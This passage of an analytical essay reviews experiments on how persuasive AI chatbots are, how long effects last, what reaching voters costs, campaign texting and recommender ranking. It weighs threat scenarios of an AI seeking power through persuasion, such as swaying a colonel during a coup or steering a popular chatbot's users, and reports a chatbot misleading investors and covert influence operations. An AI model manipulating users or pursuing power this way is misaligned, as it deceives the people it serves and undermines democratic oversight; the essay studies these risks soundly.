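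Even the tie may slightly overstate how persuasive the AI was relative to the coached debaters. People exchanged an average of 6.4 turns with the AI and 4.7 with the debaters, so the AI wrote more per conversation, about 350 words compared with 280. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900.

The AI's lead therefore seems to come from the typed format. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and a canvassing firm could presumably overcome both limits with a good library of answers. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. On the telephone or a doorstep, an AI would have to talk at roughly the same speed as everyone else. It might still be more persuasive than people there, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that.

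### Experiments in which the chatbot had no advantage

Earlier experiments found much smaller effects. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-4 on about 3,700 Americans in two studies, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants got a generic message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the questioner draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The researchers predicted that the effects would rise in that order. All four moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more effective than the others, although the experiment was large enough to detect differences of 2 points.

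The interview result is some evidence against the view that persuasion comes mostly from information, because GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments in that condition. But the researchers deliberately kept the core argument the same across conditions. If conversation is normally more persuasive because it leaves room for more arguments, their design may have removed that advantage.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos. In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A three-minute video of a teacher made the same case, and both raised support by about 13 percentage points. The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with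 ordinary adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot and the adverts won over the same share of people, but the adverts did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

The same group got a different result when it tested seven newer models on 19,145 people (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). In August 2025, four of the models raised support on the immigration question by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advert. The advert figure is an adjusted estimate from the group's earlier experiment, because the new survey showed a blank page instead of the video. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8).

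Chen, Kalla and Le offer thin evidence for their conclusion that recent gains in general ability drove a substantial increase in persuasiveness, because the instructions changed along with the models. The conclusion may still be partly true. The earlier paper's chatbots were told to use simple language, listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, much like the deep canvassing that did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* experiments. They wrote only 258 to 281 words in a typical conversation, about as many as a coached debater. The 2026 paper's chatbots had freer instructions and wrote 614 words in August and 757 in November. The earlier chatbots persuaded about as well as a human video, which is what the results for the slowed-down AI would lead one to expect from chatbots that write as little as a human.

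Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, so it provides a rough baseline for measuring the effect of newer models. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from about 3 points with Sonnet 4 to 6 with Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's model went from 1 point behind Grok 4 to 4 ahead. This suggests some improvement from one generation to the next. However, the changes are within the margins of error, and the November chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, while the August ones did not.

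The comparison also casts some doubt on the importance of facts. Chen, Kalla and Le told chatbots to use information, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. They suggest that Lin and colleagues' ban on facts might have made those chatbots worse at conversation in general, which would make facts seem more important than they are. In their own transcripts, persuasion was strongly correlated with urging people to do something, such as sign a petition, but not with citing sources and numbers. The correlation doesn't show that urging action persuades people, since a chatbot may well suggest a petition to those who are already being persuaded.

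The randomised slowdown is stronger evidence than these correlations, so the volume of material probably explains most of the AI's lead over human typists. It is less clear whether telling a given model to cite more facts will make it more persuasive, since current models may already cite plenty without being asked.

### Who was listening

Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave after two turns but excluded those who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. An exploratory analysis of Lin and colleagues' Canadian data found that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more, and such people are presumably also more willing to be paid to chat with an AI. The results may therefore overstate how much AI would persuade a suspicious, distracted voter.

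The persuaders were also strangers. This matters less for an AI than for human persuaders, because friends, doctors and party leaders have a standing with their audience that a debater in an anonymous chat lacks.

Concealing that the chatbot was an AI seems to have mattered little. Chen, Kalla and colleagues randomly had their first chatbot introduce itself as a human or as an AI, and the effect was the same. But people can know that a chatbot is an AI without knowing that it has been instructed to change their minds. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the paper's supplement, however, the researchers report telling American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealing its instructions only at the end. A voter who opens a chat on a party's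 website already knows which side the chatbot is on, and may give its arguments much less credit.

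## Whether the effect lasts and leads to action

Most of the effects described so far are changes in what people told a researcher a few minutes after a conversation. But a party needs people to vote weeks later, and a plotter needs them to do something dangerous. The value of a persuasive conversation to either one therefore depends on how long its effect lasts and how often it leads to action.

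### Signing a petition

The largest test of whether AI persuasion leads to action is in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, the researchers had commercial AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. They told the models to get each person to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed a button.

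A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are similar to, and often larger than, those of canvassing and direct messages in earlier petition experiments, although the earlier experiments differ a lot.

The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures, although they should have if the AI got signatures by changing minds. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but with so few versions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. Because the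 correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individuals, they also do not show that individuals signed petitions they disagreed with.

Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but it was the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The gain was 21.2 points when the model helped people plan when and how they would act, 20.6 when it led them through a series of small commitments, and 23.7 when it could mix all the strategies. Since even the worst strategy did well, much of the effect may come simply from a long, responsive conversation that ends in a request.

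The AI's lead over champion debaters seemed to come from how many claims it could make. If claims do little to move people to act, that lead might disappear when action is the goal.

### Mobilising supporters

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Lin and colleagues found a similar split before the 2024 US election. Their chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among opponents of the candidate they argued for. They made that candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote, but did not make opponents less likely to vote.

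Converting an opponent's voter changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as mobilising a supporter who would otherwise stay home, because it takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Suppose two parties have 300,000 supporters each, of whom 180,000 vote. If one party converts 15,000 of the other's voters, it wins by 30,000. To win by the same margin through mobilisation, it must get 30,000 of its own 120,000 non-voters to the polls, though it doesn't have to persuade any of them to switch parties.

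Mobilisation can matter even more outside elections. Usually only a small share of a movement's sympathisers march, strike, volunteer or give money. A persuader that doubled this share would double the number of active supporters without changing opinion polls, so the movement's opponents might not notice until those supporters acted.

But mobilisation requires existing supporters. A popular party has millions, while an AI seeking power for itself might have very few. A colonel who already despises the president may need only encouragement to keep her regiment in barracks, but a loyal one has to be converted first.

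There are also fewer inactive supporters to mobilize when a contest is important. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-analyses 240 American field experiments with letters, canvassing, phone calls and text messages. The effects of these tactics on turnout were 33% to 76% smaller in the elections that attract the most attention. Most people who could be talked into voting in those elections were probably going to vote anyway.

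### Giving money, and costlier acts

In the last of their 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI could also beat professionals at getting people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give to that charity in typed conversations of about ten minutes. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

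The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, compared with a control conversation. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.6. Only about 6 more people in every 100 gave after talking to the AI than after a canvasser, so most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The AI's advantage therefore extends to at least one kind of action when it follows a suitable strategy. Here the researchers had told it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

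These acts ask little of people, though. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and people easily give away a pound they have only just received. The AI had less effect on the other acts in the first petition experiment. It increased the share of their bonus that people gave to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9 points. When people could earn the organisation more money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the AI led them to make only 2.3 extra clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. These measures are hard to compare, and the AI had mostly been asking for a signature. Still, the results give no reason to assume that someone who will sign a petition will also do tedious work for the cause, let alone risk prison for it.

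Some evidence suggests that AI can get people to act against their own interests. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better choice. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share who chose correctly by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective.

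However, these investors presumably thought they were choosing the better fund. The chatbot only had to mislead them about which option was good for them, not persuade them to accept a loss they could see. A colonel who joins a coup knows what will happen to her if it fails. A persuader might hide some of the danger from her, but it could hardly hide that she was disobeying orders.

Participants in the petition and donation experiments decided right after the conversation, before anyone else could talk them out of it. Someone who agrees to strike next month has time to reconsider and talk to their family, and the effect of the conversation will fade in the meantime.

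### What is left after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had discussed British policy with the AI, the debaters or the other human persuaders to rate the same proposals again. More than two thirds of them, 2,782 people, did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations that could be followed up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

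The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, so there is no sign that changes of opinion fade faster when they come from a rapid stream of claims than from slower human argument. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, a real but small advantage given that it had been the best persuader in the experiment by a wide margin.

Some of the drop may not be decay. People may rate a proposal higher straight after a conversation out of politeness or because they think the researchers want them to, and that effect would disappear quickly. It poorly explains a difference that remains many months later. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up. This matters little for the large drop, but it is a reason for some caution about the 1.9 points that remained.

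About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, but the charity kept the money from the first. Votes and signatures also still count after people forget why they gave them. A persuader who can choose the timing may only need the effect to last until someone does something they cannot undo.

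Earlier experiments followed people for less time and found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Lin and colleagues estimated that slightly more than a third of the change in Americans' preference between Harris and Trump remained after more than a month. Vargiu and Nai treat this as an answer to the objection that the original shifts were too volatile to matter.

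This estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. To get it, Lin and colleagues checked whether the people who had moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point later. This is a correlation, although they argue that it is unlikely to mislead here. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups directly, about 26% of the original gap remained, which they could not distinguish from zero. The original gap was only 2.9 points, so a quarter of it would be well under 1 point, and the follow-up was too small to detect that reliably.

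These results suggest that the effect falls steeply in the first few weeks and then more slowly. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier research on persuasive news articles, where about half the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted for up to a month. A plotter who needs cooperation for one night could arrange the conversations for that week, but a ruler who needs it for years would have to keep having them.

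### If the conversations are repeated

Suppose an AI talks to the same person once a month, and each conversation adds 12.9 points to whatever is left of the effect from earlier conversations. If a share *r* of the effect survives each month, the total approaches a ceiling of 12.9 ÷ (1 − *r*).

If the effect decays at a constant rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, about 83% of it survives each month and the ceiling is 74 points. If only a third survives each month, the ceiling is about 19. Neither rate fits all the evidence, because the first leaves far too much of the effect after one month and the second leaves almost none after ten. The last row of the table uses a curve that fits both measurements better, in which 40% of the effect is left after one month and the remainder declines smoothly to 1.9 points by the tenth.

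| Assumption about decay | After 2 conversations | After 6 | After 12 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% survives each month | 24 | 51 | 67 | 74 |
| A third survives each month | 17 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Steep fall, then slow decline | 18 | 34 | 48 | 62 |

This is only an illustration, and a ceiling of 74 points is implausible. Somebody who starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 can gain only 60 points, and a shift near 74 would turn a typical opponent into an extreme supporter. The gap between 74 and 19 shows how much the result depends on decay in the first month. But even with a steep early fall, the figure in the last row is far too high, because small remaining effects accumulate if they last long enough. The assumption that most needs testing is that the effects add.

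One reason to doubt this is that each new conversation changes the person's view less than the one before. In the earlier example of a voter with few impressions of psychedelic drugs, one conversation raised the average of those impressions from 20 to 40. A second conversation that added the same number of equally favorable impressions would raise it only to 50, and a third to 56. The gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 6 even though the person forgets nothing and the AI never repeats itself. Shrinking gains lead to saturation, the point at which further messages to the same person add little or nothing.

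Baum and colleagues tried to measure directly whether the effects of persuasion accumulate, using articles for and against legalising marijuana written in the style of the American news channels MSNBC and Fox News. Some people read an article from the same side in two successive weeks, while others read one about grocery shopping the first week and a political one the second. They found no reliable sign that two articles persuaded people more than one. But they had at most 148 people for each combination of articles, and the estimates were so imprecise that two Fox articles could have had nearly six times the effect of one, or a large effect in the opposite direction.

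They calculated that a proper test would need between about 11,000 and 33,000 people, depending on the design, even if the second Fox article worked as well as the first. If it worked less well, which they think is more likely, the test would need even more. The earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In one, a second exposure added something, but less than the first, and in another, repetition added nothing. An AI conversation should be easier to test because its immediate effect is much larger than a short article's, and larger effects take fewer participants to detect.

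Field experiments on turnout provide clearer evidence of saturation. *How Much GOTV Mail is Too Much?* (2017) reports on a campaign that sent registered Republican women in New Hampshire up to ten "get out the vote" (GOTV) letters for the 2014 election. It concludes that the mail raised turnout, but that sending more than five letters did not raise it further.

Saturation can also carry over from one election to the next. Vote Forward, an American organisation whose volunteers write to voters, sent letters to 251,078 people before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election. According to Vote Forward's *2025 Results*, the letters had no effect on people who had already received one in 2024, and did not put them off voting. The political version of the letter was highly effective among people whom the organisation had considered writing to in 2024 but had left out. Vote Forward calls this preliminary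 evidence that voters get used to the letters.

Letters are a poor stand-in for conversations, and turnout is a different outcome from opinion. Vote Forward also found signs that letters work better when they contain something new, such as a helpline or a reminder of social pressure to vote. An AI can hold a different conversation every month, so it might take longer to reach saturation than a campaign that keeps sending similar letters. It would still need new things to say about the same subject, and models that make more claims tend to make more false ones.

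Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated persuasive conversations with an AI accumulate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. The closest data come from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how much their opinion had changed. But everyone discussed their topic with an AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the change the conversations caused, or whether the fourth added anything to the third. Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations.

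## Reaching enough people

Outside an experiment, a party or a plotter has to find its own listeners, and most people ignore political messages from strangers.

### Receiving and accepting

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, before they can accept or reject it. Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are less likely to accept them, because they know enough to notice when one conflicts with their existing views. People who ignore politics hear very few messages, though they might accept more of the ones they hear.

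The table uses invented numbers for three equally large groups of voters.

| Voters | Receive the message | Accept it once received | Change their minds in real life | Change their minds in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| In between | 40% | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Inattentive | 5% | 40% | 2% | 40% |

Participants in all three groups are paid to read the message in an experiment, so about 22% of people change their minds, compared with fewer than 5% in real life. The experiment overstates the effect most for inattentive voters, who are the hardest to reach in real life even though they seem the easiest to persuade.

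Researchers have a good reason to skip the first step, getting people to read the message. If only 1 person in 100 reads a message, and it moves readers by 10 points, the average effect on the whole group is 0.1 points. Detecting an effect that small would take an enormous sample.

### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos, also tried to get strangers to talk to a chatbot. They first spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote the chatbot at least one message. They then offered people $1 to have a conversation, spending $96 on adverts and $168 on gift cards. This advert reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73, fewer than 1% of those reached, wrote the two or more needed for anything resembling a conversation.

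To estimate how many votes the conversations would win, the researchers assumed that each one would work as well as those in their first survey experiment, where about 5 more people in every 100 supported the policy a month later. At that rate, a conversation that costs $2.64 works out to about $53 per person persuaded. The table compares the ways of reaching people that they considered.

| Method | Cost of each contact | Cost per "vote" | Possible audience | "Votes" from that audience |
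|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 110,000 users | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert paying $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 130 million adults | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | $74 | not estimated | not estimated |
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | 42 million viewers in a month | 21,000 |

The figure of 57,000 comes from applying the paid advert's response rate to about half of all American adults. If 73 of every 8,253 people have a conversation, 130 million people have about 1.15 million conversations, and 5% of those is 57,000. This would cost a little over $4 million if advertising prices stayed the same. The response rate might well be lower, because a university ran the adverts and people tend to answer universities more readily than other organisations. The $53 is also somewhat low, because it counts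 people who wrote a single message. Counting only the 73 who wrote at least two messages, as in the estimate of 57,000, raises it to about $73.

The 5 points measure support for a policy (letting undocumented immigrants pay lower university fees), not votes. People change their minds about a policy like that more easily than about a presidential candidate.

The comparison with video depends almost entirely on how much of a video's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in the real world, where people look away and think about something else. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this share. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This reduced the video's effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so at $50 per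 thousand views, each vote cost $100. They assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

With the median guess, the video costs about $7 per vote, and a month on YouTube produces 294,000 votes instead of 21,000. No chatbot in the table could match that price, even if it kept its full effect. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per vote.

It is fair to discount the effect of video more than that of the chatbot, because somebody who types two replies is at least reading, while a video can play with nobody watching. The researchers' 5-point figure for video also came from a three-minute film, much longer than most political adverts. But they found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than those on Prolific, so the chatbot's effect should be discounted too. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih,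 2026) adds that people may have thought the AI was neutral because it was part of a scientific study. The estimate is best read as showing that a chatbot could be cheaper than video if video adverts hardly work at all.

### A million texts in Wisconsin

A real campaign soon got almost the same response rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, about 0.9%. Deseret News (2026) reports that the chatbot had less than three weeks to hold these conversations.

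If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, as Chen and colleagues assumed, the chatbot won Taylor about 500 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so 500 votes could not have decided the race. Even if only a million people had voted, they would have been just 0.05% of the total. Even a chatbot that won over everyone who replied would have gained Taylor only about 10,000 votes, fewer than one for every hundred people it texted.

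The 5-point figure may be too low for undecided voters or too high for people who replied only to ask where to vote. The 500 votes also exclude any effect on the million or so people who received the opening text and didn't answer. That text alone could easily have gained as many votes as all the conversations together, since it would have needed to win over only 0.05% of those people, an effect too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

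### Texting in the 2026 midterms

By the November 2026 midterm elections, many more campaigns were trying this. Usually, a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 was about halfway to its target of 100. Its chatbots introduce themselves in a sentence, ask a question, and answer any reply within 30 seconds.

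Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It also said 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations. The company said 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. If the same share of its conversations were that long, it had between 2,000 and 6,000 long ones, which are the closest equivalent to the conversations in the experiments.

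CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that campaign chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so capacity is clearly not the limit. A small campaign can now answer far more voters than its volunteers could. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots even though he was "personally pretty against AI". But nobody appears to have published a measurement of the texts' effect on midterm votes, and counts of texts and conversations don't measure it. The companies selling the service also have an obvious interest in reporting large counts.

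Campaigns may gain more from using voters' replies to find persuadable people than from what their chatbots say. Convos and Vector Political both record which issues voters raise, and Kalla and Broockman's work with canvassers showed how much choosing the right voters can help.

Using AI does not seem to make voters much less willing to talk to a campaign, but it may make them less willing to hear from it again. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with. Whether the campaign used a person or an AI chatbot made no detectable difference to their stated willingness to take part. However, the AI version raised their intention to avoid future campaign contact by 0.4 points in the United States and 0.5 in Britain, on a 7-point scale.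 People may react differently to real contact than to a description of it. Still, avoidance is already a problem for political texting. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that texting worked until campaigns overused it.

### Large effects in surveys, small ones in the field

A field experiment in Houston shows how much of an effect found in surveys can be lost in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a campaign tried to raise conservative voters' trust in how Texas runs its elections. A machine learning model identified roughly 148,000 voters likely to be sceptical, and the campaign sent about half of them, chosen at random, online videos, texts, cable television spots, display adverts and postcards over several weeks. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* summarises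 the analysis by Thad Kousser and colleagues.

The campaign did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, and it did not reduce the belief that non-citizens often vote illegally. It may have slightly increased trust in voting by post. Similar messages had produced large positive effects in recent survey experiments.

The messages did not come from a chatbot, and the campaign chose an unusually difficult audience, so some of the difference may come from who received them. Kousser and colleagues also had attitude data for only about 6,400 people, so small changes would be hard to detect. But they had turnout data for everyone, and five kinds of message over several weeks is more than most voters ever get from one campaign. A survey experiment on the same messages would have predicted their effect in Houston very poorly.

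An attempt to automate deep canvassing had more direct trouble with the first step. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a social media chatbot designed to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The chatbot detected the topics a person raised, chose relevant information and stories that people had written in advance, and encouraged the person to consider someone else's point of view. It was therefore much less flexible than the language models in the other experiments.

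Offer-Westort and colleagues estimated a positive effect after statistical adjustments, but people had dropped out of the groups at different rates. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and 40 leave the persuasive chat while only 10 leave the control. If the chatbot annoyed most of those 40, the 60 who stayed will look more sympathetic than the original 100 even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers also calculated the range of effects possible under different assumptions about the people who left, and that range included zero. Outside an experiment, those people would also leave the chat.

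### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on the *Science* experiments, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it and how much it moves each of them, but that the number of people varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive content is rarely more persuasive than average by that much.

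In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI was only about three times as persuasive as random members of the public. If an ordinary message reaches 10,000 people and persuades 1% of them, it persuades 100 people. A message three times as persuasive would persuade 200 more, while showing the original message to a million people would persuade 9,900 more at the same 1% rate.

Better models help. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 were over 50% more persuasive on immigrants' university fees than their earlier ones. If the same share of the effect lasted, the imagined campaign to half of American adults would gain about 90,000 votes instead of 57,000. But getting 2% of people to start a conversation, instead of 0.9%, would help more, and the persuasion experiments give no evidence that a model good at arguing would be good at getting people to start one.

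Tappin's argument has exceptions. A message's reach and its persuasiveness are not independent, since people may pass on an interesting message, and a long conversation persuades more than an advert partly because it demands attention that few people will give. The argument is also about mass persuasion, whereas a plotter who needs to persuade one colonel has to reach only her.

### What covert operations have reached

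A government or company that wants to hide its involvement usually has even more difficulty reaching people, because it cannot use its own name or existing audience. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of impact, meaning that they had posted on several platforms without spreading to authentic communities. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake political personas. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

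Tens of thousands of accounts is a small audience for a national campaign, though the operators seemed to want steady engagement more than sudden fame. These cases are old by the standards of AI, and developers can only report the operations they catch. An operation that reached millions using a model on its own computers might never appear in such a report. Still, the evidence suggests that being able to write unlimited posts is not enough to get people to read them.

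### When people ask first

Many people now start conversations with chatbots themselves, so a company with a popular chatbot already has the attention that a political campaign would have to buy. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025, and warned that the risk would grow as chatbot use increased.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to June 2026 Pew Research Center figures cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of all adults, or some 55 million people. Most of their searches presumably have nothing to do with politics, but *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election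 information, and that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

If one in ten of those 55 million people asked about the same contest, the provider would have 5.5 million conversations without buying any adverts. That is almost five times as many as Chen and colleagues' paid advert would get from half the country, and more than 500 times as many as the Wisconsin chatbot had. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points in one direction, they would move 275,000 votes.

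Voters' conversations with chatbots can be long and detailed. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, told NPR he spent hours with ChatGPT going through every race on the ballot. Other voters said they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. In Zaller's model, people must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. These voters seek out the message themselves, and they know too little about the minor races to resist accepting it. However, winning a few local offices would not be enough to control a state.

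The 5-point figure is less certain here because it comes from chatbots that openly argued for one side of one policy, and a provider would probably have to be more subtle to avoid discovery. Johnson also set the criteria for comparing the candidates, and the chatbot, which he called a people pleaser, told him that it should not try to manipulate his views. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users makes both Republicans and Democrats more confident in the views they already hold, which does little for anyone trying to push the whole electorate in one direction.

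People's lack of interest in politics also limits how many of them AI can reach. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure, and that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news. Someone who never wonders how a judge was elected will not ask a chatbot about it, however good its answer would be.

Still, a major provider's reach is far greater than anything a campaign has achieved with AI texting. It comes from years of helping people with recipes, job applications and homework, and a newcomer cannot get it by being better at persuasion. A group with an equally persuasive model but no users would have to pay for each conversation or send a hundred texts to get one conversation. An AI seeking power for itself would need to be running inside a popular chatbot already, or to persuade the people who control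 one. Social media companies have an even larger audience, and their software chooses what users see even if they never ask a political question.

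## Recommender systems as narrow engines of influence

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, usually to maximise predicted engagement such as clicks, replies and viewing time. It selects which of other people's arguments each user comes across, but it cannot write or make an argument itself. Recommender systems are the clearest existing case of narrow systems with vast reach, because the largest platforms use them to fill the feeds of hundreds of millions of people.

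### How ranking works

X, formerly Twitter, published its current ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The description that X (2026) released with the code sets out what happens when somebody opens the "For You" feed. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from a search of the whole platform for posts similar to those the person has responded to before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from a blocked account. For each remaining post, a model then predicts the probability of 15 different actions, including liking the post, replying, watching the video, following the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

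score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, the system shows the highest-scoring posts. Whatever the person does next becomes part of the history the model uses for its next predictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system ranks three posts for one person and counts only likes and replies. A like has a weight of 1.

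| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's new dog | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| A news report on free buses | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| A claim that the mayor hates drivers | 6% | 10% | 0.16 | 1.06 |

If a reply counts the same as a like, the post about the dog ranks first and the post about the mayor ranks last. Counting a reply ten times as much as a like moves the mayor post to the top, even though the posts and the predictions are the same. If the person then replies to it, the model will predict more replies to similar posts, and the feed will show more of those posts.

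Real weights can be more lopsided than this. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed to a file in the code Twitter published in 2023, in which a like counted as half a retweet and a reply that the post's author answered counted as 75 retweets.

X adapted its ranking model from the design of Grok-1, a large language model, but the ranker only produces probabilities. This makes it a much narrower system than a persuasive chatbot, and closer to a chess program. It needs no knowledge of healthcare or defence, because other people supply the arguments. It is also easy to train, since every post somebody scrolls past is a trial that gives a result within seconds.

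### Changing what people want to see

A recommender system can change the person whose behaviour it predicts. For example, a person might click on 30% of the cooking posts they see and 20% of the political ones, but become more interested in politics after seeing 20 political posts and click on 50% of them from then on. Over 100 posts, showing only cooking would bring 30 clicks. Showing only politics would bring 44, with 4 from the first 20 posts and 40 from the other 80. A system that maximises the next click will therefore keep showing cooking, while a system designed only to maximise clicks over all 100 posts will show politics from the start and make this person more interested in it.

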